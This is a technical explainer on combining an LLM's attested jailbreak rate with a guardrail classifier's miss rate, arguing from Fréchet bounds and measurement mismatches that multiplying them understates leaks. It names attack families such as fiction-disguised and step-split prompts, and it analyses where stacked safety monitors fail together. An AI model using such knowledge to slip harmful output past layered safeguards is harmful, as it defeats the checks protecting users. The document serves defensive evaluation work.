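# Combining the attested error rates of a model's refusals and a guardrail classifier when their failures are dependent

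## The two error rates and the case for multiplying them

An application that runs on a large language model, such as a bank's customer assistant or a government chatbot, usually has two defences against people who try to get harmful help from it. The model itself is trained to refuse certain requests, and a guardrail classifier, which is a separate detector, reads the request, the answer or both and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The organisation that builds the application (the integrator) often gets the model from one supplier and the guardrail from another, and each supplier states how often its own product fails. Customers, auditors and regulators also want to know the rate at which both fail on the same attempt, which neither supplier can give alone.

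The quickest way to estimate how often both defences fail together is to multiply their individual failure rates. The result is right if the failures are statistically independent, meaning that a failure of one defence makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely. Measurements from 2026 show that failures of stacked defences often coincide more than independence predicts, and the true rate can then be many times the product.

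### What each rate counts

In the simplest arrangement, a user's request goes to the guardrail classifier first. If the classifier flags it, the application returns a fixed refusal and the model never receives the request. If the classifier passes it, the model answers or declines, and if the guardrail also reads answers, it checks the model's response before the user sees it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that both the classifier and the model can refuse, and that published safety figures add their refusals together. Because a block replaces the model's answer, the record of a blocked request does not show what the model would have done.

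The jailbreak rate is the share of harmful attempts on which the model gives the harmful answer instead of refusing. Research papers usually call this the attack success rate. They also use that term for the rate measured on a whole system with its guardrails switched on, so readers have to check whether a figure describes the model alone or the whole system.

The miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that the guardrail classifier fails to flag. Most such classifiers score each text and flag it when the score passes a threshold, so the miss rate depends on where the threshold is set. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones, and any classifier can reach a miss rate of zero by flagging everything. A miss rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless traffic that the classifier wrongly flags at the same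 threshold. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, for example, Karne (2026) set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts, then counted what it missed.

An attested rate is an error rate that a supplier states in a signed or otherwise accountable document, along with the conditions under which it was measured. These include the product version, the threshold, and the attack family, meaning the general method the testers used to produce harmful attempts. The supplier is answerable for its own figure, but not for how its product behaves alongside another supplier's.

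Suppose that the model's supplier attests a jailbreak rate of 4%, that the guardrail's supplier attests a miss rate of 5%, and, for now, that both figures hold for the same population of harmful attempts. An attempt leaks when the model complies and the classifier misses it. Karne uses "leak" in the same sense and explains why leaks matter more than the other outcomes. A catch adds nothing if the model would have refused anyway, so misses matter only on requests the model would answer. The integrator needs the leak rate, which is the share of harmful attempts that leak.

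### What the two rates leave open

Out of 1,000 harmful attempts, the model complies with 40 and the classifier misses 50. If x is the number of leaks, the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| Per 1,000 harmful attempts | Classifier misses | Classifier flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | x | 40 − x | 40 |
| Model refuses | 50 − x | 910 + x | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

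The suppliers' figures fix the totals along the edges, which statisticians call the margins. They do not fix x. It cannot exceed 40, because a leak requires the model to comply, but any whole number from 0 to 40 fits both attested rates exactly. Four of the possibilities look like this:

| Leaks | Model complies, classifier flags | Model refuses, classifier misses | Model refuses, classifier flags | Conditional miss rate |
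|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 910 | 0% |
| 2 | 38 | 48 | 912 | 5% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 930 | 50% |
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 950 | 100% |

The last column holds the conditional miss rate: the classifier's miss rate on only those attempts with which the model complies. With it, the leak rate follows exactly:

leak rate = jailbreak rate × conditional miss rate

The leak rate is the share of attempts that get past the model multiplied by the classifier's miss rate on those attempts. This follows from the chain rule of probability and needs no assumption about how the two components relate. If 40 of 1,000 attempts get past the model and the classifier misses half of them, the leak rate is 4% × 50%, or 2%.

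The product estimate uses the classifier's overall miss rate in place of the conditional one, giving 4% × 5% = 0.2%, or two leaks per 1,000 attempts. This is safe only if the classifier does as well on the 40 attempts the model fails to refuse as it does on the full 1,000. Those 40 are not a random sample, because they have already got past one safety-trained system. The overall 5% mostly reflects the other 960 attempts. A classifier could miss all 40 and only 10 of the remaining 960 (about 1%), and its supplier's 5% would still be correct.

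Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same relation as a correction to the product. With j for the jailbreak rate and m for the miss rate:

leak rate = j·m + φ·√( j(1 − j) · m(1 − m) )

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between two yes-or-no indicators, one for each component's failure. Multiplying the two error rates assumes φ = 0. For rates of 4% and 5%, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.2% + φ × 4.27%. A correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in most fields, raises this to 0.63%, about three times the product. When failures are rare, the product is so small that even a weak correlation adds more than the product itself.

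The formula requires both components to receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed caution that a safeguard that rewrites the prompt changes the next safeguard's input, though a classifier that only passes or blocks a request leaves it unchanged.

### The argument for multiplying

Multiplying the error rates draws on an older idea, defence in depth, which is the use of several imperfect protections so that one can fail without disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a core principle of risk management and notes that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input and output filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates it with a "Swiss cheese" diagram, in which each slice has holes that other slices can cover. This claim is modest and mostly sound, since adding a classifier helps whenever it catches anything the model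 lets through. By Alotaibi and Ahmed's algebra, a positive correlation shrinks this gain but doesn't remove it unless the classifier misses everything the model lets through.

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards often gives a very low combined rate. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together in one case in ten billion. Dung and Mai add that if the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in one case in ten.

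Other recent texts multiply failure rates in the same way. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the chance that a single attack passes n defences, each failing with probability p, as p to the power n. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, a seven-layer design for government chatbots, estimates that a gradually escalating attack would get past four of the layers with probabilities of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, and multiplies these to get 0.045%. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with invented rates, in which a model refuses 60% of direct attempts to override its instructions, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. The share of attempts that succeed falls from 40% with the model alone to 6% with all three.

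Multiplying is easy, and it uses the only figures the integrator has, the two attested rates. A conditional miss rate applies to one pairing of model and guardrail, so a guardrail supplier whose customers use fifty different models would have to test against all fifty to attest a rate for each. Any estimate other than multiplying the two rates needs a value for φ, which nobody has supplied. An integrator with no information about overlap can therefore argue that there is no reason to write down 10 leaks per 1,000 rather than 2.

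The components also look dissimilar. One writes text and the other labels it, and different companies may have trained them on different data for different purposes. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) recommends layering different guardrails because their mistakes are "likely to be uncorrelated". Patil formalizes this intuition. Layers that come from different fields use different features of a conversation, such as token patterns, meaning, or the conversation's path over time, and the less the features of two detectors overlap, the lower Patil's bound on the correlation of their failures.

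Some measurements support multiplying the two rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied automatic checks on the actions of AI agents. A layer of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. The product of these rates is about 1.4%, close to the 1.3% that the two checks missed together. However, two language-model judges missed 5.2% together, while the product of their rates was 1.1%.

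Reliability engineers also multiply failure probabilities. In layer of protection analysis, analysts of chemical plants routinely multiply those of successive safety layers, but only if the layers are independent of each other. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) lists the ways in which real layers are only "almost" independent: they draw on the same electricity or cooling water, share parts of an instrument loop, or stand where one fire would reach them all. The process-safety firm Primatech advises taking credit for only one of several layers that share a cause of failure, and suggests the one most likely to fail as the conservative choice. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309 1B* has a separate heading for common-cause failures in its chapter on failure probabilities. For dependent layers, *Quantifying the Conditional Dependencies between Layers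 of Protections in Event Tree Analysis* (2021) recommends conditional probabilities as the more accurate method, which again means applying the chain rule.

So the precedent supports multiplying the rates after someone has shown that the failures are independent, and two separately attested rates do not show that. Under Primatech's conservative rule, an integrator who has only those two rates would claim a leak rate of 5%, which is the guardrail's miss rate alone. That is 25 times the product estimate and slightly above the 4% that total overlap would produce.

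The argument from dissimilarity is weaker than it looks, because it infers how components fail from how they work. Alotaibi and Ahmed criticize the layering literature in general for assuming that failures are independent because the mechanisms appear different, without estimating the dependence. Patil concedes that three of the four layers in the 0.045% calculation depend on understanding the meaning of the same text, and a sensitivity table raises the result to 8.2% when the correlation setting is 0.7. The formula that accompanies the table yields about 4.3% with those inputs, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but both figures are roughly a hundred times the 0.045% product or more. Patil calls for measurements to settle the matter.

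Darapaneni and colleagues also list cases in which the product rule fails, but they keep it as a starting point because the calculation shows which attacks only one layer can stop. In their example, an input classifier reduces the success rate of attacks hidden in a retrieved document only from 80% to 76%, because it never reads the document. This rough model is good enough for finding such gaps, but it is a poor basis for a leak rate that an integrator has to sign off on.

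### The cost of a wrong product

Multiplying the two attested rates gives an estimate of 2 leaks per 1,000 harmful attempts, but the same rates are compatible with as many as 40. For a service that receives 100,000 harmful attempts a month, the estimate is 200 harmful answers reaching users, and the actual number could be as high as 4,000.

Multiplying the error rates can understate leaks by much more than it can overstate them, so independence is not a neutral guess for an integrator. The product can be too high, since a classifier might be strong where the model is weak, but it overstates leaks by only 2 per 1,000 even if the failures never coincide. If they always coincide, it understates leaks by 38 per 1,000.

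The guardrail's value also depends on the size of the overlap. At 40 leaks per 1,000, the classifier still flags 950 harmful attempts, which will look impressive in a log, but the model would have refused all of them without it. The guardrail then prevents no harmful answers and still produces false positives. Yang notes that a stack misses only when every layer misses, whereas any single layer can raise a false alarm. Patil estimates that seven layers, each able to block on its own, would wrongly refuse about 7.8% of legitimate queries. An integrator who adds a layer because of the product estimate is therefore certain to block some legitimate queries, in return for a reduction in leaks that nobody has yet measured.

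## Checking that the two attested rates describe the same event

The tables above use 4% and 5% as row and column totals in the same table. This is valid only if both suppliers tested the same kind of attempt and defined failure in compatible ways. If they did not, the two rates cannot be combined this way, whatever the value of φ. An integrator should therefore compare how the suppliers measured their rates before asking how the failures overlap. The documents that come with AI components help with part of this comparison, mainly by identifying who stated a rate and which file it describes.

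### What a signature proves

A supplier signs a document by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes, and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact document. If the document also lists the hash of a model file, the integrator can hash its own copy of the file to check that it has the same model.

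A signature on "jailbreak rate 4%" proves who stated the rate, which file it describes, and that nobody has changed the number since. It doesn't prove that the supplier measured the rate carefully, and even a careful measurement may not hold for the people who write to a bank's assistant.

Proposals for signing AI components mostly concern how developers built them. In *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), developers sign and version the training data, code, weights and configuration, and link each item to the ones it came from. *TAIBOM* warns that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure". *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs the training itself, so it doesn't rely on the developer's account. The platform hashes the datasets, the model and the metrics, and signs the result using in-toto, a framework that produces a signed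 record of each step in a supply chain. *AIBoMGen* argues that without some outside check of this kind, a model card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its results) remains a self-declared statement.

AIBoMGen covers only training, and so far only for classification and regression tasks, so it cannot be used to attest a jailbreak test. A supplier could apply the same technique to a safety evaluation by signing the hashes of the model, test prompts, grading code and results together. The signature would tie the 4% error rate to a particular test, but the integrator would still have to judge whether that test resembles its own traffic.

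Hashes also help less with hosted models. An integrator that uses a model only through a supplier's interface has no model file to hash, so it has to rely on the version name returned with each answer.

### Where an error rate sits in a bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first list of minimum elements for one in May. The list has seven groups of elements, including metadata (with the author's signature and a timestamp), models, datasets and key performance indicators, according to SecurityWeek. The indicators cover both the whole system and its components, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, so they are an obvious place to record an error rate. The guidance is voluntary, according to the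 law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

Two file formats dominate in practice, CycloneDX and SPDX. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, which gives each machine-learning model a model card with a list of performance metrics. The format of a metric in CycloneDX is very small:

| What the integrator needs | Place in CycloneDX 1.7 |
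|---|---|
| The rate | A "value" field |
| What the rate measures | A "type" field, in free text |
| The part of the test it covers | A "slice" field, name only |
| Uncertainty | A lower and an upper bound |
| The test set | A separate list of training and evaluation datasets, with no link from the metric |
| Sample size | No field of its own, though a dataset's description may mention it |
| Grader and threshold | No field |
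| Failures shared with another component | No field |

None of the four metric fields is mandatory, so the file is valid even if a supplier enters only "4%". To fill the gaps, a supplier can add its own name-value pairs to the model card or attach a signed and dated note. The note can refer to the model card as a whole but not to a single metric, because metrics have no identifiers. Both methods depend on the two suppliers using the same names for the same things.

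*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 field by field. It lists places in SPDX for the base model, benchmark summaries, evaluation datasets and metrics, but no place for metrics in CycloneDX. This seems to be an oversight in the paper, since a page of code documentation for CycloneDX 1.6, *Class ModelCard_QuantitativeAnalysis_PerformanceMetrics*, lists the same four fields as version 1.7.

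More importantly, when they tried a bill of materials on their laboratory's own language-model platform, they found that it could list a system's components but not how those components interact to create vulnerabilities. A leak is one such interaction. Newer proposals still have this gap. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) adds an AI agent's permissions, approval steps and hashed prompts to the inventory, but none of its field groups is for error rates.

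CycloneDX 2.0, announced for the fall of 2026 with Ecma's approval expected in December, should help with provenance. Each determination in a file is meant to record the technique, tool, confidence, evidence, time and the party that made it, so that a file can include both a supplier's conclusion and an auditor's. The announcement does not cover how two components fail together.

Developers of frontier models also publish safety results in system cards, which describe a whole service. Nathanson and colleagues consider recent ones, including OpenAI's for GPT-5, largely descriptive. A jailbreak rate reported there may come from a test with the developer's own filters running. If the integrator's access to the model doesn't include those filters, the real jailbreak rate is higher than the stated one. If it does, the stated rate already reflects the effect of one classifier, and the integrator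 is adding a second.

### Which attempts the testers made

The first thing to compare is each supplier's harm policy, the list of what it counts as harmful. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 harmful attempts on the bank's assistant seek help with fraud, and the model's supplier tested for fraud but the guardrail's supplier did not. If the classifier misses all 100 and the model complies with 4% of them, fraud alone produces 4 leaks, twice the product estimate for all 1,000 attempts, even though each attested rate is correct under its supplier's own policy.

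The source of the prompts matters too, because a component usually does better on material its developers have already seen. Yang's fixed text-matching rules missed 6.2% of the actions they should have blocked in the collection the developers had tuned them on. They missed 6.1% in a second collection, whose failures the developers had used to add missing rules. In a third, which covered cloud systems and other areas the rules did not target, they missed 52.9%. No attacker was trying to evade the rules in any of the three. A supplier could truthfully attest 6% from the first two collections, but that figure would be of little use to an integrator whose traffic resembles the third.

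The most damaging mismatch is probably in the attack family. Suppose the guardrail's supplier tested with blunt prompts, such as a plain request for help laundering money, while the model's supplier tested with the same requests disguised as fiction or split into innocent-looking steps. The table uses invented figures for the two rates that nobody attested.

| | Blunt prompts | Disguised prompts |
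|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak rate | 0.1% | 4% (attested) |
| Miss rate | 5% (attested) | 60% |
| Product | 0.005% | 2.4% |

The attested rates come from different columns, so their product of 0.2% is not the joint failure rate for either column. It is 40 times too high for blunt prompts and 12 times too low for disguised ones. This error arises even if the failures within each column are independent, so a perfect estimate of φ from either column would not correct it.

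The maximum of 40 leaks per 1,000 still holds for disguised prompts, because the model's 4% compliance rate was measured on them. It would not hold if the suppliers had used each other's prompts. The 4% would then apply to blunt prompts, and the model might comply with 30% of disguised ones. With a classifier miss rate of 5% on disguised prompts, as many as 50 per 1,000 could leak.

The comparison should also cover how much effort went into testing each component, because an error rate can change greatly with the attack family and the time spent on it. One supplier may have sent prompts from a fixed list, while the other paid specialists to attack its product for a week. The documents should include the number of queries and whether the testers adapted their prompts to the component's responses.

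Suppliers also count repeated samples differently. A language model's answer to the same prompt can vary, so some testers draw one answer per prompt, while others draw ten and count the prompt as a successful jailbreak if any answer is harmful. If each answer had an independent 4% chance of being harmful, the ten-answer rate would be 34%. The real figure will differ because answers to one prompt are not independent, but the two methods still measure different events. A classifier that reads only the request will usually give the same verdict all ten times. Multiplying a ten-answer jailbreak rate by the classifier's per-prompt miss rate therefore gives, at best, the share of prompts that get a harmful answer past both safeguards within ten attempts, not the share of attempts that do.

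### What counted as a failure

Even if the suppliers use identical prompts, they may define failure differently. One tester of the model may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, while another counts only answers that would help someone do harm. The loose definition gives a higher jailbreak rate because it includes vague or useless replies. A classifier that reads answers may correctly pass those replies, and the integrator would then count harmless text as leaks. Under the strict definition, the integrator may miss leaks, because an answer the model's supplier considered too vague to count may breach the bank's own policy.

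The choice of grader can also hide the cases the integrator is looking for. If the model's supplier graded answers with the integrator's guardrail, any harmful answer the guardrail missed would count as safe and be left out of the jailbreak rate. The measured leak rate would then be zero no matter how many harmful answers the guardrail missed. A grader built on similar technology could cause a smaller error of the same kind, so the integrator should ask which grader each supplier used and how often it agreed with human reviewers.

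Some classifiers can return a third verdict, "review", which sends the case to a person instead of passing or blocking it. Yang compared counting review as a catch with counting it as a miss. One language-model judge returned review on 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked, far more often than the other checks did. This judge was the most accurate on the panel when review counted as a catch, missing 1.4% of the actions, but its miss rate rose to 9.8%, which was ordinary for the panel, when review counted as a miss.

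The choice between the lenient and strict counts reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time the lenient count favoured the judge that deferred most. The lenient count made that judge look more accurate and its errors less correlated with those of the other judges. It also halved the number of significant results in a comparison of different stacks, from 12 to 6. Under the lenient count, adding the judge to three others produced 21 extra catches, of which 8 were only referrals to a person. Finally, the apparent advantage of mixing judges from different vendors shrank by half under the strict count.

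The right count depends on the application. If the guardrail's 5% miss rate counts review as a catch, and the classifier refers another 5% of harmful attempts to a person, the miss rate is 10% in an application that has no reviewers and lets those attempts through. This doubles the product estimate to 0.4%, before any adjustment for overlap. Yang recommends that evaluations state which verdicts count as a stop and give the main results both with and without review counted as one.

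The classifier's threshold also needs checking, because the integrator can change it. If the bank raises it to stop fewer harmless messages, the attested 5% miss rate no longer applies, so the integrator needs the miss rate at the threshold it will use.

The meaning of the miss rate also depends on whether the classifier reads requests or answers. If it reads requests, the miss rate is naturally a share of harmful requests. If it reads answers, its supplier must test it on harmful answers from some model that complied, so the miss rate is a share of harmful answers. This second rate resembles the conditional miss rate, so multiplying it by the jailbreak rate is easier to defend. However, the test answers may not resemble those of the integrator's model, which may comply on other topics or in another style.

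The text around the request can also make a test easier. Yang ran one judge with and without a human-written description of each action, and these descriptions often named the threat. On the collection of cloud and similar actions, the judge missed 5 of 87 without the description and none with it. If a classifier is tested with helpful labels or context that the application won't supply, its measured miss rate will be too low.

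### Sample size, version and date

A rate reported without a sample size can be very uncertain. If 4% means 40 successes in 1,000 attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9% to 5.4%, but if it means 2 in 50, the interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. For a classifier that missed 5 of 100 prompts, the interval is 1.6% to 11.3%. Multiplying the upper ends for the two small tests gives about 1.5%, nearly eight times the 0.2% found by multiplying the rates themselves, and this still assumes independence.

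Versions are harder to check than they appear, because a supplier may have tested the full model while the integrator runs a compressed one. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* shows how to identify a model by the hash of its exact revision, and how to list separately the compressed copies that suppliers make for smaller computers. The integrator's instructions to the model can also affect refusals, which is one reason to record a hash of those instructions, as Dutta and Moharir propose.

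For a hosted model, the name in the integrator's settings may not identify the model that answers. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of test cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only sign of the change was the field recording which model answered each call. Opus 4.8 supplied 79% of the verdicts on actions to be blocked in one collection and 32% in another, so a comparison between the collections was partly a comparison between models. Yang dropped a plan to analyse only the majority version because it would have kept only 279 of the 560 actions. In another test, Yang requested "deepseek-chat", and a model named deepseek-v4-flash answered all 1,638 calls.

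Error rates can change a lot between model versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of Yang's 560 actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, a difference that Yang attributes mostly to the version. Rates can also differ when the recorded version is the same. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 48 actions in one collection of verdicts and 72 in another that used different instructions and batch sizes. That 50% increase would also raise the product of the two attested rates by 50%. Both suppliers should therefore record which model answered each call, as Yang recommends, and the settings used.

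The integrator can use the date of each test to spot outdated rates. Since the test, a supplier may have updated a hosted model, and attackers may have published new methods. Two rates measured a year apart can cover different attack families even when both documents use the same name for them.

### What to request from suppliers

Most of these mismatches disappear if the integrator can see results for individual prompts. Each supplier would provide one row per attempt, containing a prompt identifier and either whether the model complied or the classifier's score and verdict. The integrator could then match the rows by identifier and count the attempts that got past both, which is the missing x in the first table. Scores are more useful than verdicts alone because they let the integrator apply its own threshold.

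The two suppliers' results can be matched prompt by prompt only if both ran the same prompts, so the integrator or an auditor may have to provide the set. Suppliers who won't reveal their prompts can identify each one by a hash, although a single extra space in one copy of a prompt is enough to prevent a match. If the classifier reads answers, the guardrail's supplier would also need the answers that the integrator's model gave.

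If per-prompt results are unavailable, the next best thing is a breakdown by attack type, with counts as well as percentages. In the example with disguised prompts, it would have shown that the guardrail's supplier had no results for the attacks on which the model was weakest. The integrator could then have asked for a test of those attacks instead of a full new evaluation.

The third request is for the identity of each component's base model, the pretrained network that its developer fine-tuned. A guardrail and a chat model from different companies may have the same base model, which is a reason to suspect that they share weaknesses. Suppliers can state this easily, since SPDX has a field for the base model and CycloneDX's guide has a section on declaring a model's pedigree.

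Some suppliers will decline to answer. When Nathanson and colleagues tried their questionnaire on a working platform, many of the questions required information that developers had not published, so they recommend accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. The integrator can accept that answer here too, but an undisclosed base model is not evidence that the two components have different base models.

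## The highest leak rate that two separate rates allow

Suppose the checks succeed and the integrator accepts that both the 4% and the 5% hold for its own harmful traffic. The two rates then set an upper limit on the leak rate, however the failures overlap, but they don't determine its exact value.

### Deriving the limits

A leak requires both components to fail, so the leak rate cannot exceed the smaller of the jailbreak rate, j, and the miss rate, m.

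The lower limit comes from counting the attempts on which at least one component fails. Adding j and m counts each leak twice, so the share of such attempts is j + m minus the leak rate. That share cannot exceed 100%, which means that the leak rate is at least j + m − 1. Together:

max(0, j + m − 1) ≤ leak rate ≤ min(j, m)

For rates of 4% and 5%, j + m − 1 is negative, so the lower limit on the leak rate is zero. The upper limit, called the Fréchet limit, is 4%, which is twenty times the product estimate of 0.2%. The lower limit is above zero only when the two rates sum to more than 100%, as they can under a strong attack. If an attack gets the model to comply 70% of the time and the classifier misses it 80% of the time, at least 50% of attempts leak.

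The table of possibilities showed that 0 leaks and 40 leaks per 1,000 attempts each fit both suppliers' figures, so no formula that uses only the suppliers' figures can give a narrower range.

Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, trace these limits to George Boole, who in 1854 published a "major limit" and a "minor limit" for how often two things occur together. Boole credited the minor limit to Augustus De Morgan, who reasoned that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both. Even earlier, Charles Stanhope had designed a machine that finds both limits with two slides, one of wood and one of red glass. The slides overlap as much as possible when pushed in from the same side and as little as possible when pushed in from opposite sides.

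Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow the limits without knowing more than the separate probabilities, which is one reason they are named after him. Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding later found similar limits for whole probability distributions, according to Rüschendorf's *Generalized Hoeffding-Fréchet functionals and mass transportation*.

### No certified credit for the second layer

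The bank's assistant has a leak rate of 4% without a guardrail, and the highest leak rate that fits the two attested figures is still 4% after adding one. The guardrail may well be stopping most of what the model lets through, but the separate rates don't establish that it stops anything, so the integrator cannot claim that adding it gives any certified reduction in the leak rate.

The limit always equals the failure rate of the stronger layer. If the guardrail missed only 1% of harmful attempts, the limit would fall to 1%, and the model's refusals would not lower it further. Improving the weaker layer lowers the limit only once its failure rate falls below the other layer's. Cutting the guardrail's miss rate from 5% to 4.1% leaves the limit at the model's failure rate of 4%, while cutting it to 2% lowers the limit to 2%.

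The same reasoning applies to more than two safeguards. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a design for guarding high-risk generative AI systems, bounds the joint miss rate of several detectors by the smallest of their individual miss rates. It allows multiplying the rates only when the failures are mutually independent, and calls such independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact".

For n layers with failure rates p₁ to pₙ, the limits are:

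max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ rate at which all fail ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves the equivalent statement for the chance that several AI agents all succeed, and shows that both ends of the range are attainable for any number of agents. Multiplying the rates relies more on independence as layers are added. If the bank adds a third layer that misses 10% of harmful attempts, the product falls to 0.02%, but the limit stays at 4%, 200 times the product.

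### False refusals, where one error is enough

A harmful answer gets out only if every layer fails, but the application turns away a harmless request if any layer blocks it. Suppose the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and the classifier has a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 harmless requests, the model refuses 200 and the classifier flags 100. If the model also refuses all 100 that the classifier flags, the application turns away 200 requests. If the two groups don't overlap, it turns away 300. The combined rate of false refusals therefore lies between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates, here between 2% and 3%.

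The table adds layers one at a time. The third layer misses 10% of harmful attempts and wrongly flags another 1% of harmless requests.

| Layers | Product estimate of the leak rate | Highest possible leak rate | Possible rate of false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Model and guardrail | 0.2% | 4% | 2% to 3% |
| Model, guardrail and third layer | 0.02% | 4% | 2% to 4% |

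Assuming independence introduces little error in the last column. For the model and guardrail it gives 2.98%, almost the worst case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found the same thing for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In the fragment they studied, the conclusion needed all seven components to hold, and they asked how much confidence each component required for 95% confidence in the conclusion. Adding up the doubts, which is safe under any dependence, gave about 99.3%, and so did multiplying the confidences, which assumes independence.

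An integrator who assumes independence throughout will therefore get a nearly worst-case figure for false refusals and a nearly best-case figure for leaks.

### Why overlap hurts one rate and helps the other

Out of every 1,000 harmful attempts, the model fails to refuse 40 and the classifier misses 50, for a total of 90 failures. A leak is an attempt on which both fail, so each leak accounts for two of the 90. If there are 2 leaks, 88 attempts defeat at least one component. If there are 40 leaks, only 50 attempts do. More overlap therefore means that the same failures fall on fewer attempts. That would help a system that breaks when any part fails, but it harms a system like this one, which breaks only when every part fails.

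*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) quantifies both effects for agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the kind of attack, so an error at either step spoils the result. The average correlation between errors in Li's tests was 0.298. If two steps each fail 5% of the time with that correlation, the chance that at least one fails is 8.33%, compared with 9.75% under independence. The chance that both fail is 1.67%, which is 6.7 times the 0.25% expected under independence. The same correlation that makes a chain of steps more reliable therefore makes its components less reliable as backups for each other.

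Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more layers all fail together. Li constructs two cases in which three components each fail half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. All three fail together 4% of the time in one case and 27% in the other. If the failures were independent, the rate would be 12.5%, so the same slightly positive correlations can occur with a joint failure rate well below or well above the product of the separate rates.

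### Adding sampling error

The 4% limit treats the attested figures as true rates, but they come from tests of limited size. The Clopper-Pearson method uses the binomial distribution to find the highest true rate that is plausible given a test's results. For the jailbreak rate, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which a test of 1,000 attempts would produce 40 or fewer successes only 5% of the time.

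| Test result | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | 97.5% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts | 4% | 5.18% | 5.41% |
| 50 misses in 1,000 attempts | 5% | 6.29% | 6.54% |

The integrator can report the smaller 95% limit, 5.18%, with 95% confidence if it decided to rely on the model's rate before seeing either result. If it picks the smaller limit after seeing both, it has two chances to be wrong, so its confidence may be below 95%.

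Suppose both true error rates are 4% and the failures always coincide, so the leak rate is also 4%. Each 95% upper limit has up to a 5% chance of falling below 4%, and the smaller limit is below 4% whenever either one is. If the suppliers tested separately, the chance of this is at most 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). With 97.5% limits, it is at most 4.9%.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding when evidence justifies deploying an AI system, includes the general rule, known as the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of several limits is wrong is no more than the sum of their error probabilities, even if the tests are related. Two limits at 97.5% therefore give at least 95% confidence overall, and the integrator can report a leak rate of at most 5.41%. The same correction applies to false refusals, where the integrator adds two upper limits and needs both to hold.

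Suppliers may already have published the 97.5% upper limit needed here. It is the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side.

The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 attempts are independent, and test sets often break this assumption. If a tester wrote 100 templates and filled each in ten ways, and the template alone determines whether an attempt works, the test amounts to 100 attempts with 4 successes. The 97.5% limit is then 9.9% instead of 5.4%. Suppliers should therefore state both the number of prompts and how many distinct templates or methods they came from.

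### When deployment differs from the test

Even a perfectly measured rate applies only to the mix of attempts in the test. If the integrator can say how far its own mix might differ, it can still get a limit. Sort harmful attempts into kinds, such as plain requests and requests disguised as fiction, narrow enough that a component's failure rate on each kind is the same in the test and in deployment. If no kind is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test, then:

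deployed rate = sum over kinds of (deployed share × failure rate) ≤ sum over kinds of (k × tested share × failure rate) = k × tested rate

Suppose k = 3 and the model's supplier tested 900 plain requests and 100 disguised ones. The model complied with 40 of the disguised requests and no plain ones, so its tested rate is 4%. If 300 of every 1,000 harmful attempts on the bank's assistant are disguised, and the model again complies with 40% of those, it complies with 120, for a deployed rate of 12%. This is three times the tested rate, so the limit of k times the tested rate is attainable.

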